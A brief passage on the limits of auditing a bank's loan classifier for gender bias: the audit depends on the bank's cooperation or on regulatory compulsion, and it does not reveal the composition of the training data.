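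The bank's public form returns individual decisions, so an auditor can use this method only if the bank agrees to answer comparisons or a regulator forces it to. The audit also measures only how the classifier treats people, so a bank could pass it without revealing how many women were in its training data.
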